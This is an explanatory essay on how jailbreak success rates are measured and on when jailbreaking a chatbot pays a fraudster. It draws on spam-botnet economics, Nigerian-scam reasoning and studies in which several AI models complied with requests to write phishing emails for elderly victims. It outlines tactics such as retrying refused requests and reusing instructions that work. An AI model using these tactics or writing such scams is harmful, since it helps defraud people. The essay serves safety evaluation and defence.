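# Which jailbreak success rates matter, given what attacks cost and earn

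## What a jailbreak success rate measures and when an attack pays

A jailbreak is any way for a user to get an AI model to produce something its safeguards should block. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want them to refuse requests such as those for working malware, help with a chemical weapon, or messages that trick people out of money. Researchers test how reliably a model refuses by attacking it many times and reporting the share of attempts that produce the blocked output. Papers usually call this share the attack success rate, or ASR.

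A 1% success rate is too low to be useful for some attacks and far more than enough for others, depending on what each try costs, how many people one answer reaches, how many of them lose money, and what else the attacker could have used. A short formula can combine these quantities with the success rate, but the rate has to be chosen carefully because published percentages measure several different things.

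### Safeguards and universal jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests or answers, and some also monitor the model's reasoning or internal activity as it answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend using these layers together, since one can catch what another misses. Their organisation, FAR.AI, is a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers.

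Anthropic wrote in 2026 that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. The most valuable kind to an attacker is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a field. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares it to a recipe that consistently gives harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic remark. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

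Researchers set different thresholds for "most." *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of one such screening system, gave its testers ten target questions and graded the answers for detail. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on at least 75% of a field's 72 requests. That threshold is sensible for weapons work, which takes many questions, but a criminal who needs one good scam email doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

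### One try or hundreds

To compute a success rate, researchers take a list of requests that the model should refuse, often 50 or 100 of them. They apply the attack to each request and pass the model's responses to a judge, which may be a person, a simple word filter or another language model. Then they divide the successes by the total.

Papers divide by different totals when they calculate a jailbreak success rate. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the rate as the proportion of attempts that breach the safeguards, and notes that usage varies. Many papers count requests instead of attempts. Under the common definition, given by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a request counts as a success if any of up to K responses to it passes the judge. If K is at least 100, an attack that fails 99 times and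 works on the hundredth scores the same as one that works on the first try.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a well-known comparison in which a new attack scored 89% on a model and an older one scored 31%. The researchers behind the new attack had drawn 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but had drawn only one response for the older attack. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, so the gap may be weak evidence that the new attack is better.

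Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 without any jailbreak. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards. The researchers gave it 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, and at least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were also fairly innocent. Of ten that the original study had classified as forbidden political activity, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

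Rankings can flip for the same reason. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed one attack a single response per request and another up to 25, the first had a success rate of 32% and the second 64%. With five responses each, the first reached 66% and the second 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could run, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

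### Not refused, or usable

Some judges are lenient. The simplest kind counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by that test. When a language model graded the answers for how specific and convincing they were, 4 of the 150 passed (2.7%). For one of the three target models, the researchers read the 50 responses that another automated scorer had picked out and found that 31 merely restated the request.

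Better judges make mistakes too, and these matter most when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

A judge's true positive rate is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of failures it wrongly passes. When Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's strict automated judge against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly passed 2.3% of failures. If an attack truly worked once in a thousand tries, a judge with those error rates would report a success rate of about 2.4%, nearly all of it from false positives. Ordinary benchmarks therefore cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, a difference that can determine whether a mass attack makes money.

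Randomness in the judge adds more noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) note that the usual method counts a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they made the judge deterministic, so the judge caused it, not the models under attack. Their test set was small, with ten prompts in some configurations.

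An attacker wants usable output, meaning a jailbroken answer good enough for their purpose. This is a stricter test than non-refusal, because a jailbreak can make the answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless mathematics questions, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

That discount has shrunk as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% on average, and only 2% under the most effective jailbreak. The loss was 40% in a preliminary trial where the model worked as an agent on a longer task. For text such as a scam email, though,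 it now seems safest to assume that a jailbroken answer from a leading model is nearly as good as an ordinary one.

### What retries do to a low rate

From here on, p stands for the probability that a single try yields a usable output. If tries are independent and p stays the same, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. If each try has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 95% after 300. At one cent a try, 300 tries cost $3. An attacker who stops at the first success needs 1/p tries on average, or 100 tries for $1 in this case.

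One cent is a realistic order of magnitude for the cost of generating a short text. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of a tailored phishing email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4, then the stronger model.

The formula is roughly accurate in tests. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked a small open-weight model and succeeded on 67.5% of their targets within three attempts. If every target were equally hard, they would have succeeded on 98% within ten attempts, but they measured 90.8%. After they trained the model to resist, they succeeded on 11.7% within three attempts. The formula then predicts 34% within ten, and they measured 38.3%. Some requests are harder than others, so the formula is only a first approximation.

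Menon and Cheng (2026) observe in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that retries also increase the risk of detection, since every extra call gives the model's operator another chance to notice the attack and step in. They propose a score that deducts more from a success the more calls it took. This lowered one attack's score from 60% on the ordinary measure to 48%. The researchers chose the size of the deduction themselves, so the lower figure doesn't estimate how often a real operator would catch an attack.

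### The profit model

A criminal who wants money can compare what a usable output costs with what it brings in. The comparison needs eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | success rate: the chance that one try gives a usable output |
| a | cost of one try |
| F | search cost: the one-off cost of finding a jailbreak that works |
| n | number of usable outputs obtained before the jailbreak stops working |
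| m | number of people whom one output reaches |
| s | cost of delivering the output to one person |
| c | conversion rate: the share of people reached who end up paying or losing money |
| v | the attacker's take from each victim |

Since one success takes 1/p tries on average, a usable output costs a/p. Miah and colleagues similarly divide an attacker's average effort by the success rate. Against one type of attack, their defence cut the success rate from 86.7% to 1.7%, a factor of about 50. The effort per success rose more, by a factor of 122, because the attacker also had to make more attempts on each target.

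On the income side, each person reached is worth cv to the attacker on average and costs s to reach. An output that goes to m people is therefore worth

W = m(cv − s)

Over the life of the jailbreak the attacker collects W for each of n outputs, pays a/p for each of them and pays F once:

profit = n(W − a/p) − F

Setting the profit to zero and solving for p gives the break-even rate, the success rate at which the attack's income equals its cost:

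break-even rate = a / (W − F/n)

This is the break-even rate, above which the attack makes money. If the formula gives more than 100%, or if F/n is at least W, no success rate is high enough.

Suppose each try at a scam costs one cent, one person in a thousand falls for the message, and each victim loses $50. Ignoring search and delivery costs for now, each person reached is worth five cents. If each message goes to one person, as when a chatbot writes them individually, W is five cents and the break-even rate is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. A developer who holds the success rate at 10% has made this scam unprofitable. If the scammer sends the same message to a million people, W is $50,000 and the break-even rate is one in five million. No developer has shown that its safeguards keep the success rate that low, and no ordinary benchmark could show it with the judges described above.

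Delivery costs can make an attack unprofitable even when safeguards do not. They grow with the audience, so reaching more people does not lower the cost per person. At three cents a person, the one-person scam needs a success rate of 50%. At five cents, delivery takes all the income, so the scam cannot make a profit at any success rate or scale. Some frauds cannot avoid this cost, because the criminal has to talk to each victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run a fraud on an online marketplace, notes that even an automated scammer pays for the text of every conversation.

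The search cost is different because the attacker can spread it over many outputs. FAR.AI's lowest estimate of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak is about $58, for the weakest model it tested. Spread over 2,320 outputs, $58 reduces the earnings from each by 2.5 cents, which doubles the one-person scam's break-even rate to 40%. With fewer than 1,450 outputs, the scam loses money at any success rate. The sender of a million copies earns back the $58 many times over with the first output.

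How large n gets depends mostly on the developer. Timm and colleagues expect jailbreak prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers set their own timelines for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

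Detection also makes n depend on the success rate. Suppose each try has a small chance q of leading to a patch, after which the attacker must search again. The jailbreak then lasts 1/q tries on average and yields p/q usable outputs. Each try effectively costs qF more than its price, so the break-even rate becomes (a + qF)/W. With a search cost of $58 and one patch per ten thousand tries, the extra cost is about 0.6 cents per try, which raises the break-even rate of the one-person scam from 20% to about 32%. Faster patching would raise the break-even rate further, even if the success rate stayed the same.

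### When something else is cheaper

Making a profit is not enough to make a jailbreak worth using. The attacker may have a substitute, meaning another source of the same output, such as a downloadable model, resold access to a commercial one or a human writer. If the substitute costs r per usable output, the attacker will jailbreak only when

a/p + F/n < r

If r is ten cents, each try costs one cent and there is no search cost, the jailbreak is worth using only if its success rate is above 10%. An attacker who jailbreaks for profit has to meet this condition and also break even. The table applies both conditions to the same scam at different scales.

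| People reached per output | Worth of one output | Break-even rate | Rate above which the attacker would choose to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.05 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | $5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | $500 | 0.002% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | 0.00002% | 10% |

In the bottom row, jailbreaking is still profitable at any success rate between one in five million and 10%, but buying the output for ten cents is slightly more profitable, so the scam would continue without the jailbreak. Even at a success rate of 50%, the jailbreak saves the scammer only eight cents on a message worth $50,000. A developer who lowers the rate from 50% to 5% keeps its own model out of the scam, which may be worth doing, but doesn't protect the victims.

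In the top row, the substitute costs more than the output is worth, so the scammer would lose money by using it. Here, whether the crime takes place does depend on the safeguard. The same would be true at any scale if no substitute could provide the output.

Comparisons of this kind predate the current models. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) compared the cost of AI-written propaganda posts with that of human writers, and examined how much a developer could raise a propagandist's costs by monitoring the use of its model. Sometimes the alternative to AI is better only on price. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that, according to insiders in the romance-scam business, the labour of trafficked workers still cost less than paid access to a language model.

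### Harm that the profit model misses

The formula includes the attacker's gains but not the victims' losses, which are often larger. A hacker may sell access to a company's network for a modest sum, and the company may then spend far more on rebuilding the network. The break-even rate doesn't depend on the damage, so a developer who considers only the attacker's profit will tolerate too high a success rate for crimes of this kind.

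Attacks that lose money also do damage. Suppose the one-person scammer goes ahead at a success rate of 10%, half the break-even rate. Ten thousand tries cost $100 and yield a thousand messages, and one recipient loses $50 to the scammer, who is still down $50 overall. A well-informed criminal would stop there, but a beginner who has misjudged the odds might carry on for some time.

Other attackers do not seek profit, such as anyone who wants a biological weapon in order to kill. For them c and v have no meaning, and the useful quantities are the number of people who try, their chance of succeeding and the damage if they do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds a simulation from these quantities. Each simulated attempt starts on a random day and becomes more likely to succeed the longer it runs, at a pace that depends on whether safeguards are in place. When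 somebody releases a universal jailbreak, every attempt under way keeps its progress and continues at the pace of an unprotected model. The simulation gives the expected damage per year, which a developer can compare with the risk it is prepared to accept.

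## Spam from the Storm botnet

Spammers have made money at success rates far below any that jailbreak researchers can measure. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) followed almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy and counted 28 sales. The emails came from the Storm botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malware and controlled remotely.

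### How the researchers measured it

Before this study, the evidence on spam's success rate was anecdotal. An IBM researcher had claimed that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day", and there was no public data to check this against.

Storm had three levels. A few master servers issued orders, many worker machines sent the emails, and proxy machines passed messages between the two. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies. They then altered the orders passing through these machines, replacing the links in the emails with links to their own copy of the pharmacy's website.

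Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping basket but got an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale, though they could not tell whether the buyer would have paid. They also filtered out automated visitors, such as the programs that security companies use to inspect links in spam. The study added no spam, since the workers would have received the same orders through other proxies.

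The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.00303% | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.0000081% | 1 in 376 |

That is one sale per 12.4 million messages. Spam filters were a large part of the reason. The researchers could not count how many messages reached inboxes overall, but they had Storm send the same spam to test accounts. Gmail let through about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages, Yahoo about 2 in 100,000 and Hotmail none.

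The pharmacy's rate is uncertain because it rests on only 28 sales, a number that chance could produce if the true average were anywhere from about 19 to 40. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against using their rates in any other context, and those rates differed widely even between kinds of spam that the same botnet sent within a few weeks. In two other campaigns, Storm sent fake electronic postcards to trick people into installing its malware, which the researchers replaced with a harmless program. About one message in 229,000 led someone to run the program, more than 50 times the pharmacy's rate.

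### Who could profit from one sale in 12.4 million

The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that spam services charged a little under $80 per million. At that price, hiring a service for this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and brought in about $2,700.

The spammer would have kept only part of that. Online pharmacies paid commissions of around 40–50%, so the spammer's income was at best about $3.93 per million. The researchers conclude that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile. In the profit model, the delivery cost s was far above the expected income per person, cv, so the campaign would have lost money even if the text had been free.

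Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suggest this was because Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves. The pharmacy campaign targeted almost the same mix of email providers as the postcard campaigns, which only the owners had a reason to run. The target lists for both also included email addresses that Storm had copied from infected computers, which the researchers did not see in Storm's smaller campaigns.

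The owners paid no delivery fee. Their main expense was building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers. They could use spam to replace lost machines, since the postcard campaigns could infect an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new ones per day.

The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, pharmacy sales came to around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. If Storm had sent at that rate all year, it would have sold about $3.5 million worth of drugs and its owners would have kept perhaps half. That income would have been more than enough to pay three programmers, though far less than millions of dollars a day.

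A tiny success rate was enough for the spammers because each extra message cost almost nothing. Advertising by post costs at least $250 per thousand recipients and gets a response from about 2% of them, according to the same paper. At Storm's success rate, a mail-order company would spend over $3 million for each sale.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and most of the harm fell on people who never bought anything.

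### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research generalises from cases like this. He divides attacks by what happens to the total cost C when the number of targets N doubles:

scalable attack: C(2N) < 2C(N)

non-scalable attack: C(2N) = 2C(N)

Spam scales because sending twice as many messages costs a botnet's owner little more, whereas an attack that takes an hour of research on each victim needs twice the research to reach twice as many victims. Income from both kinds of attack grows in proportion to the number of targets, so an attacker who can scale gains more from each expansion.

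Herley uses a campaign of Storm's size to show how large the difference is. If 350 million emails brought in $2,800 and the sender just broke even, they also cost $2,800. An attacker who instead spends an hour on each target, and values that hour at the American minimum wage, can reach 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer's income at $100 per victim, she needs 28 of them to pay, a rate of about 7%, or 900,000 times Storm's. Alternatively, she can target people from whom she can take much more than $100, but she needs some way to identify them.

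In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, 4.5 times as many. But he calculates that with income as low as Storm's, personalising a message would have to cost less than $0.00002 to be worthwhile. Even if a chatbot could do it for a tenth of a cent, that would be 50 times too much for pharmacy spam, though it might be cheap enough for a fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim.

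In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) use the same reasoning to explain why most people with poor security come to no harm. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. An attack can work on many individuals and still lose money, because the attacker also pays for the attempts that fail.

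### People who reply but never pay

Some frauds are scalable attacks only at first. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks the victim for money to release it. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but once somebody replies, the scammer must spend hours writing back. Most people who reply eventually become suspicious and drop out. Herley calls these dropouts the scammer's false positives in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012).

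Let d be the share of repliers who eventually pay, C the cost of corresponding with one person, and G the net gain from one who pays. Answering everybody is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of repliers pay, for example, the attacker profits only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a conversation (C). For pure spam, C is close to zero, so almost any share of paying repliers is enough.

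Suppose a scammer can choose between two emails. Each conversation with someone who replies costs $20 in labour, and each victim pays $1,500. The net gain per victim, G, is therefore $1,480, and the scammer makes a profit only if more than 1.3% of the people who reply end up paying.

| Email | Replies | People who pay | Income | Cost of conversations | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | 1,000 | 10 | $15,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
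| Absurd story | 100 | 6 | $9,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |

Herley argues that scammers mention Nigeria because many people associate the country with scams, so only the most gullible reply. The absurd email finds fewer victims but makes more money, because it puts off nearly everyone who would have wasted the scammer's time.

Herley doesn't test this explanation. His evidence is that 51% of the emails on a website that collects scams mention Nigeria and another 34% mention some other West African country. He has no data on what scammers earn with different stories, and some scammers may copy emails from others.

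Scammers can also lose money through bad luck. If one conversation in a thousand leads to a payment, Herley calculates a 36.8% chance that the first thousand produce nothing. At $20 per conversation, the scammer has then lost $20,000 and cannot tell whether to keep going or give up.

### What carries over to retrying a chatbot

The same calculation applies to an attacker who keeps retrying a jailbreak. If one try in a thousand succeeds on average, a thousand tries have about a 37% chance of all failing. But at one cent a try, the attacker loses only $10, and most attackers would continue.

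Storm's one in 12.4 million is a conversion rate, c in the profit model, so it is not a benchmark for jailbreaks. It measures how recipients responded to a message that had already been written, whereas a jailbreak's success rate determines what it costs to get the message written. For Storm that cost was trivial, because its software automatically varied a template's wording for each recipient to get past filters. A few templates were enough for hundreds of millions of emails, so a jailbroken chatbot would have saved Storm's owners very little.

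At one cent each, chatbot queries also cost 125 times the retail price of sending a spam email. An attacker with a success rate as low as Storm's would spend $124,000 on queries for each usable output, which few crimes could justify. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley discusses an old proposal to charge a small fee for every email, which would stop spam from scaling. AI companies that bill for each query already charge such a fee, except to attackers who use free or stolen accounts.

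Other differences favour the attacker. Herley points out that two billion internet users cannot each face a determined attacker, because there aren't enough attackers. This shortage protects people with weak passwords, but not a handful of leading chatbots, which any number of attackers can target at once. If one attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the others can copy it.

A model's developer can see every jailbreak attempt and fix the model for everyone. Email providers had to deal with Storm separately, and many did it badly. Kanich and colleagues checked a widely used blacklist of machines that send spam. Among the workers listed after they started sending, half were listed within an hour and a half. But more than 75,000 workers had connected to the researchers' proxies alone, so Storm's owners could lose some and still send spam. Thousands of mail systems also seemed to ignore the blacklist.

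For a jailbreaker, the false positive equivalent to a person who replies but never pays is an answer that looks right but is useless. Refusals are easy to recognise, so they cost only the price of the query. Suppose that of 100 tries at one cent each, one gives a usable answer, four give convincing but wrong ones, and the rest are refusals. If testing an answer costs $5, the attacker pays $1 for the queries and $25 to test the five answers, which raises the cost of a usable output from $1 to $26. Testing a scam email takes only a quick read and costs almost nothing. When an answer takes days of work to check, convincing wrong answers could protect better than a low success rate.

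Chatbots could also take over the scammer's conversations. If this cut the cost of each conversation in the example from $20 to 20 cents, the absurd email would earn $8,980 and the plausible one $14,800. The scammer would no longer need to discourage anyone from replying, and could try to attract as many replies as possible.

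## Phishing emails and romance scams written by chatbots

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or a charity to get the recipient to open a harmful link, give away a password or send money. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested how often chatbots agree to write such messages and how many people fall for them. About 11% of the 108 older volunteers clicked a link in an AI-written email.

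Refusals hardly reduce a scammer's profit when a single text that the chatbot agrees to write can be sent to thousands of people. They could reduce the profit from a scam that needs new text for every victim, but the requests behind such scams often look too innocent to refuse.

### Refusals and clicks among older people

Heiding and Lermen gave six leading models of the time 40 requests each for messages aimed at older people. In ten requests they asked openly for a scam, in another ten they left out any mention of crime, and in two more groups of ten they tried to persuade the model that its safeguards did not apply. They used another AI model to judge the 240 answers, and counted any answer containing a phishing message as a success for the attacker, even if it included a disclaimer.

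Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least often. The other four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more groups. Seven successes in ten tries could come from a true rate between about 40% and 90%, so these figures give only a rough ranking. Heiding and Lermen point out that a user can easily rerun or slightly change a refused request.

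The emails for the volunteers came from a separate exercise with the news agency Reuters. According to MediaPost, a marketing news site, reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. The volunteers, who belonged to two seniors' groups in California, each received one to three emails.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
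|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

Heiding and Lermen report a total of 268 emails, one fewer than the sum of the rows. Twelve clicks from 268 emails is a rate of 4.5%. This is the rate to use in the profit model, because the sender pays to deliver each email. The 11% figure is the share of people who clicked at least once.

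The table is weak evidence of which chatbot writes the most dangerous emails, because it compares only a few texts that journalists selected. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that five of the nine emails drew clicks. ChatGPT's result of zero clicks out of 33 is also compatible with a true click rate as high as 10%.

The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Heiding and Lermen describe those who clicked as "compromised", but the link only led to a page explaining the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Someone who clicks may therefore still not lose money, and the study did not measure how many people would have gone beyond clicking.

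### What a click is worth

An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), also estimated the attacker's profit from spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them into four groups of about 25.

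The first group received an ordinary phishing email, and the second received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual email. A human checked the last group's emails and sometimes corrected them. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets.

| | Ordinary phishing | Human experts | AI alone | AI with human checks |
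|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients who clicked | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Working time per email | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Hourly profit if 0.6% of clicks pay | −$34.20 | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$24.60 |
| Hourly profit if 2.35% of clicks pay | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| Hourly profit if 7.9% of clicks pay | −$29.60 | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $108.80 |

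Of the five cents, four pay for the AI and one pays for a share of a new domain name, which the attacker needs because spam filters block domains that send too many emails. The profits are calculated after subtracting the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, which the attacker could have earned elsewhere. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, the AI working alone made a profit in all three cases, while the human experts made a profit only in the most favourable one.

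The AI emails did no better than the experts' emails, so their whole advantage in the table comes from the time they save. But the calculation counts half an hour of the experts' time for each recipient, even though the experts wrote a single email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group. If that half hour is divided among 25 recipients, the experts' profit in the middle case rises to about $52 an hour, not far below the AI's $66. The AI's advantage would return with a larger and more varied group, because one email would not suit everybody.

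The step from clicks to money is the weakest part of the calculation. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many people who click on a phishing link go on to lose money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing. Their middle value of 2.35% is the median across industries, and the extremes come from real estate and from food and drink. The true rate could be well below this range, because someone who clicks on a food advertisement may already want to buy, while someone who clicks on a research job doesn't expect to pay for anything. It could also be well above the range, because a fake login page asks only for a password. In the Storm campaign, only 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy.

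The $136 payoff per victim is an industry estimate. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high.

Despite these problems, an AI email with a 54% click rate and a $136 payoff covers its five cents if about one click in 1,500 leads to a payment. Including the minute of working time, which costs 58 cents at the American wage, raises the required share to about one click in 120. Building the tool takes an estimated 260 hours, or $16,120. At the Russian wage and the middle conversion rate, the attacker would need 10,213 targets to recover that cost.

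The text itself may have become even cheaper. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write about 18,000 emails based on 200 people's public Instagram posts. They put the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, and under a cent even with GPT-4, an older model, but the prices and text lengths they give for GPT-4 work out at about 1.2 cents. They argue that the attacker's main difficulty is now getting the emails past spam filters rather than writing them.

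Seventy people rated a sample of the emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75, real phishing emails 4.44 and genuine office emails 3.11. People evidently found the AI emails plausible, but none were sent, so we don't know how many people would have clicked.

Asking people directly doesn't settle that either. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. In 36.9% of 1,436 answers, the workers chose "open the link" over investigating, deleting or reporting the email. They knew the emails were simulated phishing. The links did not work, and the survey offered no option to ignore a message. Francia and colleagues stress that the answers are stated intentions, not clicks.

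The survey's 36.9% is eight times the click rate among the older volunteers, so using it in the profit model instead would multiply the expected income by eight. The ratio isn't a correction factor, because the two groups saw different emails. The survey is more useful for comparing emails with each other. The share choosing to open the link rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only the workplace to 43.0% when it also included the person's job, a colleague and a shared project. Wrong details lowered the share, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't write any.

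### One campaign at 90% and at 1%

Suppose a scammer sends one of the emails from the study of older people to 10,000 similar people. At a click rate of 4.5% and the borrowed conversion rate of 2.35%, about one recipient in 950 pays. At $136 per victim, the scammer takes in $1,431. Delivery at one cent per email costs $100, which leaves $1,331 to pay for the text. The example ignores the scammer's working time.

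If each try costs 1.2 cents and succeeds 90% of the time, the text costs 1.3 cents on average. At a 1% success rate, the text costs $1.20. Making the model refuse 99% of requests instead of 10% therefore reduces the scammer's profit from $1,331 to $1,330. The scammer would break even at a success rate of about one in 110,000.

The scammer also wants a good email, and the Reuters reporters kept only nine out of several dozen. If one in five accepted texts is good enough, a good one costs $6 at a 1% success rate, and the scammer has to spend some time reading. This would still barely change the profit.

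The uncertain quantities affect the profit far more. If 0.6% of the people who click end up paying, the profit falls to $265, and at Storm's 0.27% it falls to $62. But the payoff might be much higher than $136. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or roughly $33,000 for each of about 147,000 victims. This average covers every kind of online fraud, and people who lose large sums may be more likely to report them, but it shows how uncertain the $136 figure is.

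Defenders can gain more by making emails more expensive to deliver than by making chatbots refuse to write them. The delivery cost of one cent per email assumes that a domain costs $1 and can send 100 emails before filters block it. If the domain cost $15, the campaign would lose money even if the text were free. Heiding and Lermen propose identity checks for anyone buying a domain, which would have a similar effect. Such checks would not stop the personalised emails of the 2024 experiment, because those bring in $1.72 each at the middle conversion rate.

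### When every message must be new

Many filters recognise known phishing messages, so 10,000 copies of the same email are easier to block than 10,000 different ones. The jailbreak's success rate matters more as a campaign needs more different texts.

Refusals become more expensive if they put the scammer's account at risk. Let b be the chance that a refusal leads to a ban, and B the cost of replacing the account. A usable output then costs (a + (1 − p)bB)/p, because the scammer pays for the tries and also for the accounts lost along the way. The break-even rate becomes

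break-even rate = (a + bB) / (W + bB)

No study of AI accounts gives b, the chance that a refusal leads to a ban, or B, the cost of replacing a banned account. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that scammers pay $70–100 for the identities they use to set up social media profiles, which serves as a high guess for B. The last column of the table assumes that an account costs $80 and that one refusal in a hundred leads to a ban, so each refusal costs 80 cents on average.

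| Different texts for 10,000 people | Profit at 90% success | Profit at 1% success | Break-even rate | Break-even rate with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,331 | $1,330 | 0.0009% | 0.06% |
| 100 | $1,330 | $1,211 | 0.09% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | $1,198 | −$10,669 | 9% | 87% |

In the bottom row, whether the campaign makes money depends on the success rate. To make it unprofitable, the developer would have to block 91% of requests without bans, but only 13% with them. The 13% figure depends heavily on the chance that a refusal leads to a ban. If only one refusal in 10,000 did, the developer would have to block 86% of requests.

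Attackers who send personalised emails are harder to deter because each email is worth more to them. At the click rate from the 2024 experiment and a cost of four cents per try, the break-even jailbreak success rate is about 2% without bans and 33% with them.

These figures assume that the model decides separately whether to refuse each message. In the experiments, the researchers instead wrote one set of instructions and changed only the details about the recipient. Once the instructions worked, they tended to keep working. In Francia and colleagues' survey, GPT-4o returned all but four of the 1,440 emails requested. For an attacker who reuses instructions this way, refusals add to the one-off cost of finding instructions that work and have little effect on the cost of each email.

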